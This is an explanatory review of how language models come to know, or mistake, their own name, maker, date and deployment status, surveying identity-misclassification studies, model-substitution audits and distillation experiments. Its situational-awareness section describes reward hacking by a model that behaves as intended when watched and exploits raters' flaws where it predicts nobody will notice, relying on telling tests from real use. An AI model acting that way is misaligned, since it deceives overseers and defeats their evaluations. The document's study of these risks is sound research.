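# How language models reason about their own and other AI systems' status from web evidence

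## What would a language model have to know to know its own status?

People often ask a language model which version it is, how recent its information is, or whether it can open a file. The answers depend on what the model has learned about its *status*, meaning its name, maker and version, the current date, its abilities, and whether it is in training, under test, deployed or retired. Much of what it has learned about these facts comes from web text, which is often out of date or about another model.

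Saying that a model "knows" or "believes" something is shorthand for describing how it behaves. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, reproduce a formal definition along these lines: a model believes a proposition if it makes the same decisions it would make had it observed the proposition to be true. In this sense, a model believes the year is 2024 if it dates letters 2024 and calls a 2023 product new. The definition leaves open whether the model is conscious of anything.

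### From web text to a working assistant

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (Shankar, 2026) describes how developers build models in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a news report or a forum argument but has no settled name or manner. Developers then improve it with narrower, textbook-quality material, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant with a personality, habits of reasoning and the ability to use tools such as web search.

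The text in Claude Opus 5's training data came to more than ten trillion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). It included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, conversations that users had agreed to share, and text that other language models had written. In the model's name, Claude is the *family*, Opus is the *tier*, which roughly marks size and price, and 5 is the *version*.

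A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Coverage is already thin in the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Developers normally freeze a model when they deploy it, so it can learn about anything newer only from text in the conversation.

One way to supply that text is the *system prompt*, which the operator of a service places before the conversation begins. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's web and phone apps use this prompt to give Claude up-to-date information, such as the current date. The apps' prompt does not apply to the API, through which programmers build Claude into their own products. The same model can therefore receive its name and the date in the apps but neither through the API.

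### Five questions about status

Suppose someone talks with Claude Opus 5 in the Claude app on 20 November 2026, with code execution switched on. The answers below are invented, but each depends on facts Anthropic has published about the model or on this situation.

| Question | A right answer | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model am I? | Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| What is the date? | 20 November 2026 | Some time in spring 2026 |
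| What can I do? | Write a program and run it in this session | Write a program, but not run it, because language models only produce text |
| Am I deployed or under test? | Probably deployed, with a real user | In a test, where nothing has real effects |
| What other systems exist? | Claude Fable 5.2, among others, is newer | There is no model called Claude Fable |

A *misidentification* is a model's false claim to be a particular model or to come from a particular maker. Liang (2025) recalls in *The Identity Crisis* that GPT-4 claimed to be GPT-3 when OpenAI launched it. In quick experiments without a system prompt, described in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models knew their family but not their tier or version. When he asked models to estimate their own score on an index of general capability, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top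 public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast one, placed themselves at about the same level. Shankar found that the date a model takes to be today is fairly close to the end of its measured knowledge.

The five questions require different kinds of facts. A model's name stays the same from release to retirement, so a developer could in principle train it in once. The date changes daily and the list of rival systems changes every few weeks, so no training run can keep a model up to date on either. What a model can do depends partly on the model itself and partly on which tools are switched on. Whether the model is being tested can change from one conversation to the next, and a tester may have tried hard to hide it.

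### Where a model's evidence comes from

Pretraining text gives a model most of its general knowledge about AI: what a language model is, how companies train one, which models came out in which year and how they behaved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early example in which GPT-3.5 was prompted to output the source code at its own web address. The model made up code that called a large language model with properties similar to its own, presumably because its training data included enough about OpenAI to make such a guess plausible. Drawing on facts from training that are absent from the prompt is called *out-of-context reasoning*. Pretraining text may contain accurate accounts of fifty models, but it cannot identify one of them as the model being trained.

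Post-training can supply that link, because the developer controls the data and can include any number of examples in which the assistant gives its name and maker. But post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* summarises a framework, published by Anthropic in February 2026, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares base and post-trained models, and its results fit this framework. Post-training strengthened self-knowledge that was already present, and the chat format, the markup separating user and assistant turns, triggered the familiar "as a language model" voice. Almost all assistants share that voice, so it is poor evidence of which one is speaking. Post-training also cannot teach the model about anything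 that happens after it ends.

The system prompt is the most direct source for names and dates. The prompt of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the model's name, the company's current line-up, a slot for the current date and the knowledge cutoff. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the newest model of its tier, where the version from ten days earlier listed Fable 5.1. But a prompt can go out of date, an operator can leave it empty or give the model an invented name, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about its own instructions and concluded that Anthropic's published prompts omit important parts of what the model receives. Other companies may also add text that the programmer did not write. Shankar had to leave recent OpenAI models out of his date test because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every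 request.

Search can find pages newer than anything in a model's training data. These pages are useful for questions about the date and other AI systems, because the answers don't depend on which model is asking. They are less useful for questions about the model's own identity, because looking up the specifications of Claude Opus 5 helps a model learn about itself only if it already has reason to think it is Claude Opus 5.

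A model can learn about its abilities by trying a task in the conversation and seeing whether it succeeds, but its output is weak evidence of which model it is. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to tell their own text from that of other models and to name the exact model behind a passage. They concluded that models largely lack this ability. Earlier replies in a conversation may not even be the model's own, because users of the Claude app can switch models midway. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic notes that earlier messages giving a different name or cutoff may still be accurate.

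### The gap between cutoff and release

After the data cutoff, a developer needs months to finish training, test the model and prepare its launch. Most web text about a model appears at its launch or later, so the model's pretraining text describes its predecessors and rivals but rarely the model itself.

Anthropic's dates show the size of the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 in the launch-day prompt, and Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives the dates for Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.2, the cutoff is in Anthropic's model list for programmers, and the release date is in the announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

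| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | End of January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Over four months |
| Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | Late July 2026 | Just under two months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Two to three months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Over four months |

The dates also determine which related models a model can have read about. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Claude Fable 5, but its stated cutoff falls before Fable 5's launch. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 gets this history only from a notice in its system prompt, which also instructs it not to deny the suspension. The training data for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 runs into June, so it may include up to three weeks of launch coverage about a model called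 Claude Fable, but that model was Fable 5.

Text about a model sometimes enters its training data before the cutoff, because someone leaks its name or the company announces it well before it is ready. Such text tends to contain little detail, and it describes what people expected of the model. Post-training data are a more important exception, because developers collect them late. Anthropic gathered some of the training data for Opus 5 as late as July 2026, the month of release, and says they may include data from employees' use of internal model versions. Data collected late may still contain little about recent events. Shankar quizzed Opus 5 on dated events and found that it seemed to do no better than earlier models whose stated cutoff was January 2026, four months before its own.

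The amount of text about each model makes the problem worse. A model that has been public for three years has been the subject of articles, tutorials and complaints for all that time, while a model released last month has only a few weeks' worth. A network trained to predict typical text will therefore give the older name a higher probability, unless post-training or the prompt outweighs this effect.

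### Noise in web text about AI

Even text about the right model can mislead, most commonly because it is out of date. A copy of Anthropic's *Models overview* from October 2026 recommends Claude Fable 5.1 for the most demanding work, but that advice was out of date by 9 November. The list of cutoffs in one copy of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* begins with Claude Opus 4.7, but a few weeks later Anthropic had put Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 above it. Both versions of the list were correct when Anthropic posted them. A crawler may store both, and a model trained on them has no reliable way to tell which is current.

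In the months before a launch, forum users guess at a model's name, size and release date, and their guesses stay online after the facts are known. Marketing is biased in a different way, because companies choose results that are impressive. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These achievements are real, but they give a model little help in judging how often it will succeed at an ordinary task. Novels and films about thinking machines are far older than language models, and their robots and ship's computers are among the characters that pretraining teaches a network to imitate.

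Transcripts written by other models may be the most confusing material, because they are in the first person. *Claude Fable 5 Knowledge Cutoff* (2026) is a chatbot's answer that somebody posted as a web page the day after Fable 5's launch. Written in the assistant's voice as Fable 5, it gives January 2026 as the cutoff and calls that the line "I'd trust". The date was right for Fable 5 but would be wrong for a later model that trained on the page and repeated the answer as its own. Developers deliberately add such text to training data when they train one model on another's outputs, a practice called *distillation*.

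### Situational awareness

Researchers use the term *situational awareness* for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances and its ability to act on that knowledge. Ngo and colleagues, who take the term from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describe it as skill at identifying which abstract knowledge applies to the model and its present context, and using that knowledge to choose actions. They stress that it comes in degrees, can be tested through behaviour, and should not be confused with awareness as philosophers or psychologists use the word. Their examples include a model knowing what its human supervisors are looking for, that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, and which interface it acts through.

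Other papers draw the boundary differently. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out five levels of situational awareness, in which a model recognises that it is an AI, tells contexts apart (such as testing and deployment), understands its training, reasons about what its outputs will mean for its own future, and predicts its own behaviour. *AwarenessBench* (2026) limits situational awareness to knowledge of the environment and classes a model's knowledge of itself as "self-awareness". Two tests of "situational awareness" may therefore measure different things.

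Some of this knowledge is useful. An assistant that can judge its own abilities will choose better between ways of doing a task, and one that knows the limits of its knowledge can say when it is unsure. But safety researchers worry that such knowledge could also make *reward hacking* harder to catch. Post-training often rewards a model for outputs that human raters approve of, and reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting the raters' mistakes. Crude reward hacking is easy to catch, but Ngo and colleagues argue that a situationally aware model could behave as intended nearly all the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalties would then teach the model to exploit flaws more subtly. Ngo and colleagues cite a precedent in digital organisms, simple evolving programs that came to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted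 behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. This strategy needs *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, and it fails where the model's beliefs about its status are wrong.

Measuring situational awareness is hard because so much of the evidence is web text, which is also why models get their status wrong. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 a set of questions about a model's architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. Such facts are true of many language models and common on the web, so a model could score highly without being able to tell itself apart from its predecessors. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, mainly because studies cannot easily separate pattern recognition from real self-knowledge. For example,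 a model may recognise a public benchmark only because it has memorised it.

Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that gives its predecessor's name may be unable to reason about its situation, or it may have reasoned sensibly from text that ends before its own release.

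## How often do models name the wrong model or maker?

Most counts of misidentification cover only the maker and model family, because an answer such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" is easy to mark. Researchers seldom count a wrong version as an error, and models often lack information about their version. By this lenient standard, most recent models answer correctly nearly every time when asked plainly, but a few are wrong in most of their answers. Published error rates for single models range from zero to 96%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

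### The first systematic count

The early evidence was anecdotal. Users noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to name OpenAI as its developer, and iFlytek had to deny rebranding ChatGPT. Google's Gemini Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's model Wenxin. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how common such errors were in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They gathered identity questions from the internet, had language models reword them, and put the resulting 77 questions to 27 models. Some of the rewording changed the language, so that a model from an English-speaking country received questions in Chinese. Seven of the models (26%) misidentified themselves.

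Li and colleagues also sorted the possible errors into six types.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-identification | GPT-4 says it is GPT-3 |
| Reference | A model from another company gives a link to OpenAI's API |
| Capabilities | A general text model says it can diagnose illness |
| Profile | A model gives a vague or wrong account of its purpose, design or version |
| Relationship | A model from another company says it is affiliated with OpenAI |
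| Creation | A Google model says Baidu created it |

Creation errors made up 63% of the errors Li and colleagues observed, while self-identification and reference errors were almost absent. They infer that developers had already fixed the errors that had attracted attention. Spark, for instance, by then answered every identity question with the same statement of its name and maker. But the number of creation errors suggests that other fixes were narrower, and that a model could give its own name correctly and still name the wrong company as its maker.

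The 26% is the share of models that made an error, and it doesn't measure how often each of the seven was wrong. Li and colleagues ended a test session at the first error, so a model that erred once counted the same as one that was always wrong. The sample also included three sizes of GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019 that OpenAI never trained as an assistant. The comparison between open and proprietary models is weak evidence because it covers so few models, and the paper gives two different counts of the proprietary models that erred.

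In the same paper's survey of 208 users, the number willing to keep using a model fell by 14% if it made an arithmetic mistake, and by 34% to 41% if it made one of the six identity errors. Three in ten users thought the most likely cause of an identity error was that the model had plagiarised another model.

### Two sweeps in 2026

In March 2026, *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reported a test of 102 models, which its author had Claude run through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models hosted by many companies. Claude sent each model 32 prompts in English and Chinese, such as requests for its name and simple greetings, with no system prompt. It repeated some prompts, for a total of 56 requests per model. In the results, 38 models (37%) named another model at least once and 64 did not. The introduction gives the number as 36, but 38 is the right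 figure because the counts in the results add up to 102.

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale named another model most often, in 77% of its responses, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39% and Step 3.5 Flash at 27%. Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced itself as Claude in response to the message "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in one answer and naming DeepSeek as its maker in another. The grading program searched the models' visible reasoning as well as their answers, so a model could be marked wrong for something it wrote only in its reasoning.

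A larger sweep of 190 models followed in August 2026. The researcher asked eight short questions in eight languages and collected five answers to each, again with no system prompt, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the name and maker claimed in each answer. About 60% of models gave a name outside their own family at least once. Across all models and languages, about 8% of answers were wrong, but the median model was wrong in under 1% of its answers.

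These figures are consistent because the errors are spread very unevenly across models. Each model gave 320 answers, so an error rate under 1% means at most three wrong ones, and a model with even one counts toward the 60%. A minority of models with very high rates raises the average to 8%. The sweep weighted obscure and popular models equally, so the 8% doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user is to be given a wrong name.

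The main threat to this kind of test is a hidden system prompt added by the hosting company, which could contain a name and mask what the model would say without it. To detect added text, the researcher sent the message "hi" and checked how many input tokens the host reported. The message should come to no more than ten tokens, including the chat format's markup, so a higher count means that someone has added text. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 180 had at least one host that passed. The researcher ran each of these on a single host that passed, with automatic switching between hosts turned off, and ran ten further models directly. The March sweep had used a similar check and excluded 25 models because every available host added text.

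Token counts can still miss information that reaches a model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for the date through OpenRouter without a system prompt. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all gave the correct date, although the bill covered only the question's 11 or 12 tokens. The date must have reached them by a route that billing does not show, and a model's name could reach it the same way.

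### Why 60% is no rise on 37%

The two sweeps do not by themselves show that misidentification became more common between March and August, because the share of models that err *at least once* depends heavily on how many answers each model gives. The March sweep made 56 requests per model, while the August sweep drew 320 answers. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* each time, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

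| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 56 answers | Chance of at least one error in 320 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 80% |
| 1% | 43% | 96% |
| 5% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A model with a constant error rate of 0.5% would therefore probably pass the March test and fail the August one. The August sweep covered six more languages, and some models err only in particular languages. The two sweeps also tested different sets of models and marked answers differently.

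A model that makes no errors in 320 answers may still have a true error rate above zero. The usual convention is to find the highest error rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)³²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.9%. At that rate, a service answering a million identity questions would give about 9,000 wrong names. The evidence for a single language is much weaker, because 40 clean answers are compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. All these bounds apply only to the eight questions in the sweep, and a model could do worse on other questions.

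### Languages, stable errors and leading questions

On average, models in the August sweep erred least in English and most in Japanese, but individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, so it would have had a perfect score on an English-only test. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had high error rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but made no errors in Chinese.

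The researcher also checked whether models that erred kept giving the same wrong name. Kimi K2, a later release of it and Kimi K2.5 claimed to be Claude in about 95% to 100% of their errors. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen identities, none of which accounted for half of its claims. Kimi's errors look like a settled false belief, in the behavioural sense, whereas Perceptron seems to guess afresh each time. Even a model that errs consistently may be open to correction. When asked in the March sweep how it would respond if told its real name, Kimi K2.5 said in one run that it would be sceptical and in another that it would have to take the suggestion seriously, since it could not inspect its own weights.

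A model that knows its identity should correct a user who assumes the wrong one, so leading questions are another test. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o reached through OpenAI's API became confused by such questions, especially when asked which version of Claude it was. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar confusion. Assistants tend to agree with users, however, so a "yes" to "Are you Claude?" might be mere compliance. To check for this, the August sweep included three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. If a model agrees that it is Solace, its acceptance of a real name is weaker evidence of confusion. Models accepted Qwen most widely, then Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost none accepted Mistral or Llama, a difference that compliance alone would not produce.

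### Models from autumn 2026

ZenMux, a service that sells access to many companies' models, publishes more recent figures on a live page called *Data Explorer*. It asked 48 models who they were, in ten languages, and collected 50,700 answers, at least 100 per model in each language. The models named their real maker in 84.5% of answers and another maker in 8.2%. In the remaining 7% or so, they gave no identity or refused.

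Sixteen of the 48 models named the right maker every time, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the other extreme, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named DeepSeek in 8.4% of its answers and OpenAI in 77.1%. Together with Hy3 Preview from Tencent and LongCat 2.5 Preview from the Chinese company Meituan, it produced more than half of all the wrong names. The 8.2% average therefore depends largely on whether a tester includes a few unusual models. It is close to the 8% found in the August sweep, but the sweep used different models and questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

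Many low scores in these data reflect missing identities rather than wrong ones. Ling 2.6 1T, from inclusionAI, named its maker in only 18.9% of answers, but it hardly ever named another maker and mostly gave no usable identity. A score that counts only correct answers would rank it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gives users false information instead.

Language again mattered more for some models than for others. Across all models, the share of correct answers ranged from 80.7% in Korean to 90.7% in simplified Chinese, with English at 87.6%. Hy3 Preview answered correctly 98.2% of the time in simplified Chinese and 0.9% in French. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly 100% of the time in English and 67.3% in simplified Chinese, consistent with the August finding that Chinese is its weak point. Its successor, Opus 5.5, made no errors in either language.

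### Indirect questions

All these tests ask about identity fairly openly, and developers can train a model to handle such questions. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to get around this training by writing 12 prompts that embedded a question about the model, its maker or its maker's country in other material, such as a story, an unrelated request or a picture. They held ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models, skipping the three picture prompts for text-only models. If a model evaded the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions.

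Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the whole conversation. The *strict* rate is the share of conversations in which the model made a false claim directly and in the first person. The *lenient* rate adds claims that the model hedged or made while playing a role. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest strict rate at 82% (96% lenient), followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74% and Step 3.5 Flash at 66%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had strict rates at or near zero.

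Successive versions of the same model family sometimes differed greatly. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, but did not test this. A newer version can also do worse. In ZenMux's data, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 96.6% of answers, while V4.1 Flash was right in 8.4%.

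Krishna and Jain designed their prompts to produce errors, so Kimi K2.5's adversarial rate of 61% does not estimate how often users who ask for its name will get a wrong one. The follow-ups also pressed models that might otherwise have given no name, and the judge marked a response as incorrect if it contained both a correct and an incorrect direct claim. Errors can be much rarer when the question is plain. Kimi K2.6 made a direct false claim in 11% of these conversations but never named another maker in about 1,100 answers to ZenMux's plain question. The adversarial rate is more useful as a measure of how reliably a model identifies itself correctly when the conversation pushes it toward a wrong answer.

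The figures are rough even for that purpose. Krishna and Jain checked some verdicts by hand and found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. Hidden prompts may also have helped some models. The March sweep excluded Grok 4.1 because every host on OpenRouter added text to its prompts. Krishna and Jain also used OpenRouter, so Grok 4.1 Fast's near-zero rate could partly reflect an added prompt, unless the test's system prompts replaced it.

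### Why a self-report cannot prove which model is running

A customer who pays for an expensive model might ask it which model it is, to check that the seller hasn't substituted a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found it inadequate. They put identity questions 500 times each to four open models and to compressed copies of them, which are cheaper to run. The answers gave only the model family and developer. Direct questions about size or compression succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. A seller could therefore replace a large Llama with a small one, and the customer would still get the correct answer "Llama".

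A seller can also control how a model identifies itself. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, from Meta. The models' accuracy about their own identity dropped sharply, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. A more careful seller could detect identity questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also use the substitute for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal this.

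A wrong name is weak evidence that a seller has fraudulently substituted another model. When ZenMux queried DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's own service, the model said most of the time that it came from OpenAI.

Some honest services also switch between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks screen every request to Claude Fable. The apps re-run many of the blocked requests on a less capable model, using Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and certain work on AI development. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Programmers using the API have to turn this feature on, and the API then records which model handled each part of a response. After a fallback, however, later turns may go straight to the substitute model, and according to Anthropic's billing guide,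 those turns carry no fallback marker.

WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had first applied one of Fable's restrictions invisibly, to an estimated 0.03% of traffic, and then made it visible after criticism. Researchers had objected that an altered answer could look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Other companies route requests between models to save money. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) describes a router from the coding software company Cursor that picks a model for each request and reportedly cut early users' costs by 30% to 50%.

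A model's answers to questions unrelated to identity are better evidence of which model it is. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, his method uses these counts to estimate how likely each known model is to give each of the unknown model's answers. It then adds the logarithms of those probabilities for each known model and picks the one with the highest total. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

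He then audited 96 *endpoints* (particular models at particular hosts) on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 instead, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. It also called itself Gemma 4. This self-report was correct, but it was believable because the other two measurements supported it. Of the remaining three mismatches, one was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not resolve the other two.

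Unofficial resellers did much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models in places where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular services. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers most closely resembled those of a different model. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. On endpoints they had set up themselves, the method raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so they treat a match as support for a substitution rather than proof. A researcher who used one of these services to study how GPT-5 describes itself may have been studying another company's model.

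Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments a more reliable check. These are protected areas of a processor that can certify what software is running inside them. A customer could check the certificate without asking the model, but only if the provider had chosen to install the hardware.

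## Why does a model take itself for another company's model?

A model predicts its own name, like every other word, from its training and the text it has been given. It cannot look the name up. It produces a wrong name the same way it produces a right one, so explaining the mistake means finding out what made that name the most likely.

### How training and the prompt produce a name

A model learns the identities it might claim during pretraining, from web conversations with AI assistants and from articles and forum posts about them. ChatGPT dominates this material. Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, searched the pretraining data of OLMo-3, an open model whose data are public, and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. When Zhong asked the base model OLMo-3-32B who it was, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of its answers, Claude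 in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. It named no model in half of its answers.

These shares follow the counts only loosely. ChatGPT appears in the data more than 900 times as often as DeepSeek, but the model claimed to be GPT only about six times as often as it claimed to be DeepSeek. One likely reason is that the counts include mentions, such as those in news articles, that don't show an assistant giving its name.

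Teaching a base model to act as an assistant can make it more likely to claim to be another company's model, even if nobody tells it a name. Zhong trained OLMo-3-32B on 1,000 answers that people had written to everyday questions, after removing any that mentioned AI models or their makers. The rate at which it claimed to be GPT rose from 25.6% to 45.5%. Because people wrote the answers, the increase probably came from the model learning to reply as an assistant, and the typical assistant in its pretraining text was ChatGPT. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* describes a similar effect in some models pretrained only on pre-2022 text, which claim to be Siri or Alexa after being taught to be assistants without a name.

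Post-training then teaches the model its right name. The training examples have to outweigh everything the model has read about other assistants, and they may do so better in one language than in another. DeepSeek and Qwen probably make up a larger share of the assistants in Chinese web text than in English web text, so a question in Chinese also makes those names more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how these influences combine. Suppose a model's own name makes up 1% of the self-introductions it has seen, so the odds of that name are 1 to 99. Suppose post-training multiplies these odds by 2,000 in English but only by 100 in another language, where the developer supplied fewer examples. In English the odds become 2,000 to 99, or about 20 to 1, and the model answers correctly about 95% of the time. In the other language they become 100 to 99, and it is right about half the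 time. The table adds a newer model whose name makes up only 0.1% of introductions.

| Share of introductions with the model's own name | Language | Post-training multiplies the odds by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | English | 2,000 | 95% |
| 1% | Other | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | English | 2,000 | 67% |
| 0.1% | Other | 100 | 9% |

A developer who tested the first model only in English would think the problem was nearly solved. The example also lets us predict which wrong names will appear. If ChatGPT accounts for 70% of all introductions, and post-training makes the right name more likely without changing the relative odds of the others, then ChatGPT will account for about 71% of the wrong answers.

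### Learning from descriptions

Models can also learn how to behave from text that only describes a model. Berglund and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning models (training them further) on a small dataset of descriptions of invented chatbots. The data described a chatbot called Pangolin as answering in German but contained no examples of it doing so. When a prompt later called for a reply from Pangolin, the model could answer in German. This worked only if the data repeated the description in many different wordings.

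This is out-of-context reasoning, because the description was in the training data and not in the prompt. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes another case. In one of his experiments, each training document contained a single pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, related by a rule such as *y* = 3*x* + 1. The researchers then tested whether the model could state the rule, which no single pair was enough to reveal. Similarly, a model may conclude that it is ChatGPT from many separate transcripts of a helpful assistant with that name, even if no document states this.

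Developers deliberately use descriptions of a model to train it. In late 2025, Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had not announced. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a researcher extracted long passages of the document from a model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained models to follow it. The document explains who Claude should be and why, so the models could report things about themselves that no user had told them and that Anthropic had not yet published.

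### How a thousand answers can change a name

A model can also pick up another model's name from text that never mentions it. Zhong had six AI models (the *teachers*) answer the same kind of everyday questions that people had answered, and again removed any text with model or company names. Zhong then fine-tuned other models (the *students*) on 1,000 answers from each teacher, and asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

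After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. In the toy example's terms, Claude's style multiplied the odds of the name "Claude" by about 39. Training on answers from GPT-4o raised the share of claims to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%, multiplying the odds by about three. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on this model.

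Zhong's explanation is that the student has already learned from pretraining how each assistant writes and what it calls itself. Training on Claude's answers makes the student write like Claude, and it has learned that text in this style comes from an assistant called Claude. Two other results support this. Among the base models Zhong tested, the effect was larger in those with later training data, which contain more AI-written text, and training on GPT-4o's answers did not make Pythia, whose data predate ChatGPT, significantly more likely to claim to be GPT. Students also tended to name an older, more famous version than their real teacher. A large Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 12 of its 115 claims to be Claude mentioned Claude 4.

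To test whether the students learned the name from writing style, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro"). This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 percentage points of a 66-point increase, so it seems to have learned something from the content as well.

*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026), a follow-up, complicates this account. Its teachers answered while imitating one another; Gemini, for example, wrote in the manner of Claude. A classifier that told the three teachers' ordinary writing apart 82% of the time showed that the imitations had moved towards the imitated model's style, and that the students' writing then moved the same way. But the students' claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points, while their claims to be the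 model that wrote the text stayed 17.7 points above the human-answer baseline.

The signal therefore includes more than the style a classifier can detect. The caveman result is compatible with this, because GPT-4.1-mini's rewriting changed the writer as well as the style. We don't know what else in the text conveys the name. The follow-up also failed to reproduce one of Zhong's results: GPT-4o's answers made a Qwen base model 25 points *less* likely to claim to be GPT. Most conditions in both studies were run only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

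### Copied weights, web text and weak post-training

In 2024, Li and colleagues concluded that the models they studied misidentified themselves because of hallucination rather than because one company had copied another's model. Users who see a wrong name often suspect copying, so the study tested for it by comparing outputs. Versions of the same model tend to produce more similar distributions of answers than unrelated models do, and the models that misidentified themselves differed from the models they named.

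The comparison is good evidence against copied weights, but it does not rule out distillation. A student model can learn from a teacher's answers and still differ from it in most respects, as Zhong's student models did. Calling the mistaken identity a "hallucination" also doesn't explain why a model gives one particular name. For example, Gemini Pro's claim in Chinese to be Wenxin suggests that it had learned from Chinese text about Wenxin.

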